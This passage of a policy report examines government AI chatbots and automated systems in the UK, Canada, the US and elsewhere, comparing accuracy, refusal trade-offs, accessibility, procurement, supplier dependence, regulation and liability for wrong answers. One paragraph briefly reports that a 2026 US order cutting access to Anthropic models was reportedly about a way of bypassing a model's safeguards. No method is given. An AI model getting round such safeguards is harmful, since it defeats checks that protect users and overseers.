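The strict service has the better score, but people end up with more wrong answers if enough of the 120 turn to the commercial assistant. The less strict service gives 36 extra wrong answers, and the assistant gives 44 for every 100 people who ask it, so the totals are equal when 82 of the 120, or 68%, use the assistant. If fewer do, strictness reduces the number of wrong answers, but some people get no answer from anyone.

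As a general rule, refusing a question reduces wrong answers if

*share who ask elsewhere × error rate elsewhere < the official service's own error rate on those questions.*

The result depends on how accurate the alternative is. If the commercial assistant were right 77% of the time, the best score on the American food-benefit test, it would give the 120 people at most 28 wrong answers, fewer than the less strict service's 36. Refusing would then be the better policy no matter how many people went elsewhere. Assistants have improved since Canada's test, so the argument for answering more questions is probably weaker than it was in 2025.

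Barriers at the entrance work differently, because removing them doesn't make the answers any worse. If 1,000 people each ask one question of a commercial assistant that is wrong a quarter of the time, they get 250 wrong answers. If they asked GOV.UK Chat first and used the assistant only when the chatbot refused, they would get 118 wrong answers, 88 from the chatbot and 30 from the assistant. The gain disappears if the assistant is 90% accurate, the same as GOV.UK Chat when it answers.

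Local Government Lawyer reports a UK survey by the charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, in which 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about it. Only 6% of the 233 relied on the chatbot alone, and the rest also used sources such as search engines, government websites and advice centres. Commercial assistants also send people to official pages. Government Transformation's *New data reveals growth in GOV.UK website and app use* reports a noticeable rise in visitors arriving at GOV.UK from AI services, mostly from ChatGPT. Using other sources and visiting official pages would let some people catch errors that the example treats as final, although they may check less when the answer carries the GOV.UK name.

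### Trust and the decision to use a chatbot

Distrust could also explain low uptake. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment about AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions, 49% of responses favoured less use of AI by the government and 19.3% favoured more. But people who object to AI deciding on bail may still be happy to ask a chatbot about a deadline. In a DSIT survey of UK adults from November 2025 to March 2026, the most commonly reported benefit of AI was easier access to information or advice (47%), while 74% worried that the information might be inaccurate.

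In an Estonian experiment reported in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) gave people descriptions of invented encounters with a government chatbot and asked whether they would use it. People who thought it useful and trusted technology were more willing. Trust in government, explanations and the amount of information provided made no difference. Privacy concerns mattered when the chatbot provided a service but not when it only gave information. These are correlations with what people said they would do, in a country with unusually well-developed online government. They fit the Canadian click-through rates, which were highest where people most needed help, and suggest that privacy will matter more once America.gov or GOV.UK Chat starts handling applications.

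*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews research from other countries that supports part of this. In a 2020 Japanese experiment, people trusted official chatbots more for simple, structured services. In a Portuguese survey, transparency and strong regulation were the most important elements of trust in government AI. But when researchers in Belgium told people about the ethics of a government's AI, the information had little effect on their trust, which depended more on their existing attitudes.

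The Belgian study is more relevant to uptake because it tested how information affects people's views instead of asking them what matters. Agencies should therefore not expect publicity about their safeguards to win back users whom the safeguards put off. The case for safeguards has to be that they prevent errors and protect data.

### Who is left out

GOV.UK Chat requires a fairly recent smartphone or tablet. Computer Weekly lists the iPhone 8 and the fifth-generation iPad as the oldest Apple devices that can run the app, and Android devices need version 10 or later. When a reader asked GDS what it offered people without a smartphone, the team pointed to the ordinary website and said it planned to explore a web version of the chatbot.

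Some disabled people can install the app but not use all of it. According to the app's accessibility statement of March 2026, people who navigate an Android phone with an external keyboard could not select individual links in the chatbot's answers, even though the warnings tell users to check those links. Very long answers did not scroll automatically to the part the person was reading. The government had not confirmed a fix when Computer Weekly reported this in May. In August the Government Digital Service described other improvements, for screen readers and for people who enlarge their text.

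Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat also has no translation feature, because the government cannot yet guarantee that translations would be accurate. Canada's AI Answers accepts questions in other languages. Its early answers to them were weak, but the team improved them until they scored about as well as the rest. Demand for translation may be lower in Britain, since many of Canada's questions were about immigration. But Canada's approach shows that an agency can test translated answers before deciding to withhold them.

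In the JUSTICE survey, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds who had faced a legal problem had turned to a chatbot, compared with one in ten 55- to 64-year-olds, although both groups were about equally likely to have had a problem. Users also tended to be male and employed. The survey covered chatbots in general, but an official one in an app will probably attract similar users. GDS is now trying to help people with little or no experience of AI ask their first question, which may narrow the gap among those who have already downloaded the app.

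The government has promised to keep helplines and other support for people who need them. Whether that is enough depends on how closely the chatbot's users resemble the people who phone. If most chatbot users are younger people who would have used the website anyway, calls will not fall much, and cutting phone staff in expectation of a fall would hurt the people the app already leaves out. GDS could check this by publishing the age, disability and first language of a sample of chatbot users beside the same figures for helpline callers.

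## Which buying, testing and oversight practices went with better results

GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers have had few users so far, but their accuracy scores are the best documented of any in these cases. Both teams released their service in stages, had specialists mark the answers and published results before the full launch. The other cases make it hard to credit these practices for the scores.

The table leaves out the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which software played a smaller part than in the other cases, and adds a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. "Not known" means that nobody appears to have published the information.

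| Case | Who designed it | Who supplied the model | Staged release | Results published before launch | Outside testing | Way to correct or withdraw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Government department | None (fixed calculation) | Pilot in 2015, then national | No | None before launch | Appeals, one debt at a time | A$1.76 billion wrongly claimed |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Contractors | None (fixed rules) | Not known | No | None before launch | Lawsuit, then a review of old cases | 85% of software-only fraud findings wrong |
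| NHS 111 online | NHS, from its phone system | None (fixed questions) | Four pilots | Not known | University evaluation after launch | Clinicians can trace an error to a question | Safety of advice not established |
| MyCity chatbot, New York | City technology office and contractors | OpenAI, through Microsoft | Public beta throughout | No | Reporters and auditors, after launch | Staff changed settings; a new mayor closed it | Unlawful advice, then many unanswered questions |
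| Charlie, Canada | Tax agency and IT consultants | None at first; later not known | Beta for the newer version | No | Auditors' six questions | Not known | Two of six right; newer version unmeasured by outsiders |
| AI Answers, Canada | Government team | OpenAI, through Microsoft | Three trials | Yes | Experts from other departments | Team changes instructions; departments fix pages | About 95% free of errors; not yet launched |
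| GOV.UK Chat | Government team | Anthropic, through Amazon | Two large pilots | Yes | AI Security Institute before launch; charities and press after | General fixes only | 90% on a strict standard; misleading tax answers |
| US Social Security voice bot | Not known | Not known | Limited pilot reported | No | Auditors checked waits, not answers | Staff review transcripts | Accuracy not known |
| America.gov | White House design studio | Google and xAI | Not known | No | Reporters, after launch | Operators can change it without notice | Inconsistent refusals; accuracy not known |
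| Home Office asylum summaries | Not known | OpenAI, through Microsoft | Pilot, then all caseworkers | Yes | None | Staff inbox | 45 of 203 sampled summaries failed |

### Why the comparison is weak

The last column depends on the testing columns, because an agency has a score only if it marked its chatbot's answers. The rest are listed as "not known". Social Security's bot could be right 95% of the time and its entry would still be "not known". Good teams probably also use several of these practices at once, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

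The cases also differ in age, money and subject. New York's chatbot opened in autumn 2023, while GOV.UK Chat had more than two extra years of model improvements. The Canada Revenue Agency spent C$18 million on Charlie, and the foundations of New York's chatbot cost about US$600,000, so spending does not track results either. It is also easier to raise an average score across all government topics than a score on tax.

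In 2023 both the Government Digital Service (GDS) and New York were building chatbots on OpenAI's models, so the age of the technology doesn't distort a comparison between them. The two chatbots may have been about equally unreliable, but GDS measured its prototype's accuracy, found it too low for GOV.UK, and limited access to invited users. New York opened its chatbot to everyone and called it a pilot.

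The closest to a fair comparison is between two Canadian government chatbots, the tax agency's Charlie and AI Answers. Both work in English and French, and their subjects overlap, since 22% of the questions in the first AI Answers trial were about the tax agency's services. Civil servants did most of the work on both, so having an in-house team does not explain the difference in their results. From the first AI Answers trial, experts from the responsible departments marked its answers to real questions. The tax agency told Parliament that it could not say how many of Charlie's answers were right.

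Even this comparison is shaky. The auditors asked Charlie only six questions and may have been testing its old scripts, whereas AI Answers has always used a large language model (LLM). The tax agency reports about 90% accuracy for the newer Charlie, not far behind AI Answers. The two Canadian cases firmly support only a narrower claim, that the team which marked its answers from the start could find and fix its French errors.

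### Pilots, published results and outside testers

Staged release alone was only weakly linked to good results. Robodebt, MyCity and the asylum summaries all began as pilots. A pilot protects people only if a bad result can stop the launch. The Australian government had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget, and New York's MyCity beta was open to the public.

GOV.UK Chat's pilots could change the project's outcome. According to Trendall, development and trials took two and a half years before the app's users got the chatbot. The Government Digital Service (GDS) rebuilt much of the system during that time, and it lists being willing to abandon what doesn't work among the project's main lessons.

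Publishing results before launch is less closely linked with accuracy than one might expect, because the Home Office did it too. But it does help outsiders question the results. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group could only question the 90% figure for tax because GDS had published it.

Testing by outsiders has the strongest link to better results, at least in finding errors. Reporters and housing lawyers found New York's unlawful answers, tribunals rejected Robodebt's averaging, and auditors found that Canada's tax call centres answered general questions poorly. The agencies mostly had the means to find these errors themselves. Nearly all of this outside work came after the public had started using the systems. The exceptions are GOV.UK Chat and AI Answers, whose early testers came from elsewhere in government.

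Being able to withdraw a system matters as much as being able to test it. Singapore's health ministry took its chatbot down within days of the condom answer. New York took 22 months after the first investigation to do the same, and Robodebt ran until 2019 although a government lawyer had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Managers in both of these cases knew of the problems. In Singapore, no budget or mayor's reputation depended on the chatbot, which probably made the decision easier.

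### In-house teams and contractors

Government teams designed the two best-documented services and contractors built Michigan's fraud system, but civil servants also ran Robodebt, so results don't divide neatly between government and contractor work. It is more useful to ask whether anyone inside the agency understands the system well enough to test it and overrule the supplier.

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports the experience of Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled and elderly people. Thousands of people lost hours of care. The state had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, no state employee could explain how the algorithm worked, and De Liban worked it out himself.

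New York City was a weak customer with a capable supplier. Innovative Business Concepts, the company hired to plan MyCity, had advised the city to buy an existing product because that would be quicker and cheaper. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the technology office answered that relying on a single supplier was a risk. That was a reasonable concern, but the office could not produce the analysis behind its decision, and it went on to use about 50 suppliers. In a later budget plan, it asked for 24 full-time staff to replace 16 consultants, a small step back towards the in-house project it had first intended.

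### What a contract should contain

Most of the contracts behind these services are not public, so there is little evidence on individual clauses. The cases still indicate which clauses would have mattered.

**Testing.** New York's contracts listed what the planning company had to deliver, yet the city paid without being able to show that it had received the plans. Listing deliverables does little unless payment depends on receiving them. City policy required public applications to pass performance tests before release. In test results that the technology office later gave the auditors, the chatbot's slowest answers on general city services took 12 to 16 seconds, against a standard of under five.

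GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented case of how a government chatbot handles data. The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs Anthropic's model inside its own Amazon account, so only people with access to that account can reach the data. It gave no outside company access to data for development. Anthropic advised on the design and supplied engineering support under what GDS calls a "Joint Innovation Vehicle". GDS has not explained what that is, and outsiders can't tell whether other suppliers had a chance to compete.

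Axios notes that suppliers can treat how their systems work as a trade secret, which leaves people who have wrongly lost benefits with little information to use in challenging the decision. An agency that wants auditors, courts or claimants to be able to inspect a system has to write that access into the contract before signing.

To be able to change suppliers, an agency needs its instructions, test questions, logs and documents in a form that another supplier can use. The test questions are the easiest to forget and perhaps the most valuable, because without them nobody can tell whether a replacement is worse.

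The US government has made some of these practices compulsory. Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, covers federal AI purchases that began from autumn 2025. It requires agencies to settle who owns the data and the AI's output, forbid suppliers from training public models on the government's private data without consent, provide for regular monitoring, and avoid dependence on one supplier by securing the right to move data and models elsewhere. It is unclear whether the agreements with Google and xAI for America.gov contain these terms.

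### Changing models, and the order of June 2026

GOV.UK Chat has used GPT-3.5, then GPT-4o, then Anthropic's Claude. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the current version so that it can move to new models as they appear. It uses Claude through Amazon's platform, which offers models from several companies, so GDS could replace Claude without moving the rest of its system. Canada's AI Answers team can also switch suppliers.

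Other parts are harder to replace. The search compares numbers that an Amazon model produced from the roughly 700,000 stored sections of GOV.UK. Numbers from two different models cannot be compared, so if GDS lost that model, it would have to convert every section again before the search worked. GDS would also have to repeat the whole evaluation if it changed the writing model, since the instructions and guardrails suit the old one.

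Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for all customers. The order included no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

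Britain asked to be exempted from the controls, but Washington said there was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. The controls ended about 19 days after they began. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department had never explained them.

No public service appears to have been affected. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and the last model GDS publicly named for GOV.UK Chat was the older Claude Sonnet 4. This was as much luck as prudence, because a service that had moved promptly to the newest model would have lost access to it, and the same legal power could presumably be used against an older one.

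The remedy for losing access to a model is a second model from another company, already tested on the same questions. GDS chose Claude over the open models it tested, but one of those could be the reserve. GDS could run it on its own machines, and no foreign government could switch it off. If the reserve also failed, GOV.UK Chat could close for a few weeks, because people could use the ordinary website. A phone line that sends every caller through a bot first would need a plan for handling calls the same day the bot failed.

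### Asylum interviews: testing after launch

The Home Office provides the best evidence that a good pilot is not enough. It gives officials who decide asylum claims two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in other countries. The search tool reached all decision-makers in July 2025, and the summaries reached all caseworkers in April 2026. The Home Office has said publicly only that the tools use an LLM, but campaigners who obtained documents identify it as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

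The summary pilot covered 334 cases with the tool and 95 without, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). In its evaluation, the Home Office found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. It removed those from the pilot and then expanded the tool.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) reports what the campaign group learned from six months of parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed, and 30 of 56 failed again at a second review, so 15% of the sample failed twice.

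| | Share judged unfit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot (if all 334 cases counted) | 9% | about 6% to 13% |
| Live, first review | 45 of 203 (22%) | about 17% to 28% |
| Live, failed both reviews | 30 of 203 (15%) | about 11% to 20% |

The live rate was higher than the pilot's on both counts, though only narrowly on the lower one. The two checks also define failure differently. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, found the live rule in a freedom of information reply. A summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting an overview of the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on that cannot make it fail. The pilot counted missing information as a fault, so the live check is more lenient on that point, and the real deterioration may be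 larger than the measured one.

The specialists checked 203 summaries. Open Rights Group stresses that this was only 0.3% of the total, an estimate that assumes about 70,000 cases in four months because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries. The size of the sample matters more than the share checked, since a random sample of 203 measures the failure rate to within about six points whether it comes from 2,000 summaries or 70,000. The sample was large enough to reveal a problem, but too small to show whether summaries are worse for some languages or nationalities.

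The sample cannot protect applicants outside it. If it was representative and the estimate of 70,000 is right, officials received around 10,000 summaries that would have failed both reviews. Staff can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The landlords who got wrong answers in New York did not complain either, but they didn't know the law, whereas these officials had the transcript to check against.

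The government says that people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim, and a Home Office spokesperson told the magazine WIRED the same, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). But the pilot's main benefit was that officials got through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Illingworth objects that this means less time spent reading the interview. A good overview can speed up careful reading, so some of the saving may be harmless, but nobody has measured how much. In Los Angeles, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did far worse than those who saw none, and Michigan's staff confirmed thousands of false accusations.

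The design makes checking the summary harder than necessary. In the pilot, the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, links every answer to its sources. Applicants can correct their interview transcript but cannot see the summary, and nobody tells them that AI wrote it.

A minister confirmed in August that testing of the search tool had stopped altogether, and there are no plans for an independent audit of either tool. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both. Its complaint that the summaries have no quality assurance is overstated, since the 22% figure came from the Home Office's own checks. The group also reports a drop in asylum decisions since April, but that could have many causes. Its stronger point is that the public learned of the failure rate from campaigners.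 The Home Office has promised to publish new evaluations. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who last year called one tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied", has asked the group for more information.

### Rules that mostly cover decisions

Governments have written rules for automated systems, and most of them apply only when a system decides something or helps someone decide.

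In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21, also from April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

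Compliance depends on each agency classifying its own tools correctly, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had not done this for its clinicians' chat tools. Social Security has published a compliance plan, but its voice bot can give a widow the wrong rule without making any decision, so the strict duties may never apply to it.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is broader. Central government departments must publish a record of any tool, including a chatbot, that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. GDS published a detailed record for GOV.UK Chat in October 2025. In June 2026, a month after the official launch, the record still described a test for at most 2,000 people, after which GDS would remove their access. Nobody had broken a promise, but citizens who checked the register would have got out-of-date information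 from the department that runs the register.

The Home Office has registered neither asylum tool. Illingworth quotes its explanation that development began before the standard became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. Illingworth points out that three other public bodies, including the courts service, have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office also confirmed to Parliament that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook, a guide from February 2025, according to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*. It cited the pilots in explanation, but the guide came out before either tool's full release. A legal opinion that the group commissioned concluded that the tools are probably unlawful, though no court has ruled on this.

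Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department has to complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The duties grow with the level and include notice to the people affected, an explanation of the decision, testing, review by outside experts and a way to challenge the result. A tool like the Home Office's summaries would probably fall under the directive. Charlie and AI Answers only give information, so for the most part they don't. The AI Answers team therefore chose to do its careful marking, and the directive didn't require the same of Charlie.

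**European Union.** The AI Act treats systems as high-risk if public bodies use them to judge eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. That would include a model like the Dutch one. Agencies will need human oversight, records of the system's operation, an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights and an entry in a public database. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states then negotiated an amendment that sets the date at 2 December 2027. Systems that public bodies already use have until August 2030. Since the duties have not started, there is no compliance record to judge. An ordinary information chatbot mainly has to make clear that it is a machine.

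The U.S., Canadian and EU rules share a gap. They govern decisions, and a person whom a chatbot discourages from applying never receives one. The British register covers such chatbots, but it only requires a description of them.

### Who pays for a wrong official answer

In the UK, a person who relies on wrong tax advice from a chatbot usually bears the cost. The tax stays due, and Which? warns that a fine may follow. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) accepts that its own wrong advice can bind it in narrow circumstances. It asks whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it directly influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off. GOV.UK Chat's flat statement that no capital gains tax was due on a house given to a sister might pass all three tests, although the app's warnings would still count against the taxpayer.

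A taxpayer may also struggle to find the conversation they need as proof, because GDS stores conversations separately from people's identities.

The position is no better for benefits. The government can reclaim an overpayment of Universal Credit even when its own mistake caused it, though it can choose not to. Claims can be backdated by a month at most, and only for a few listed reasons, which do not include bad advice. Someone who claims late because of a wrong answer could ask for a discretionary compensation payment.

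**Canadian taxpayers who get wrong information from the tax agency still owe the tax, but the agency can cancel penalties and interest that its error caused.** The Air Canada ruling is of limited help to them because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions bind no other court. An airline can also honour a fare that it wrongly promised, whereas a tax official has no power to waive tax that Parliament has imposed. Someone could try suing the federal government for negligence, but no reported case appears to have tested this for a chatbot.

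**In the United States, people can get relief for some mistakes by government employees.** The Supreme Court's ruling in *OPM v. Richmond* blocks payments that no statute authorises, so relief has to come from Congress, which has provided some. The tax agency must cancel a penalty that results from its wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and gave adequate information. Under the Social Security Act, a person who failed to apply for benefits because of misinformation can be treated as having applied on the day she received the misinformation.

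Both provisions refer to misinformation from an "officer or employee", and it is unclear whether that includes a chatbot's answer. If it doesn't, a widow can recover the months of benefits she lost if a clerk told her the wrong rule, but not if the voice bot did, even though the agency decided which of them would answer her call.

Congress could close that gap with a few words of legislation. The objection is that an agency liable for every answer would make its chatbot refuse more questions, and some of the people it turned away would get worse answers elsewhere. Limiting the relief to penalties and lost application dates would reduce the agency's liability, and Blank and Osofsky have proposed the part about penalties. That relief would put most people where a correct answer would have left them, since they would have owed the tax anyway. It would not help people who acted on a wrong answer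 in a way that can't be undone, like the former Navy worker who earned too much or a brother who would never have given away the flat if he had been given a correct answer.
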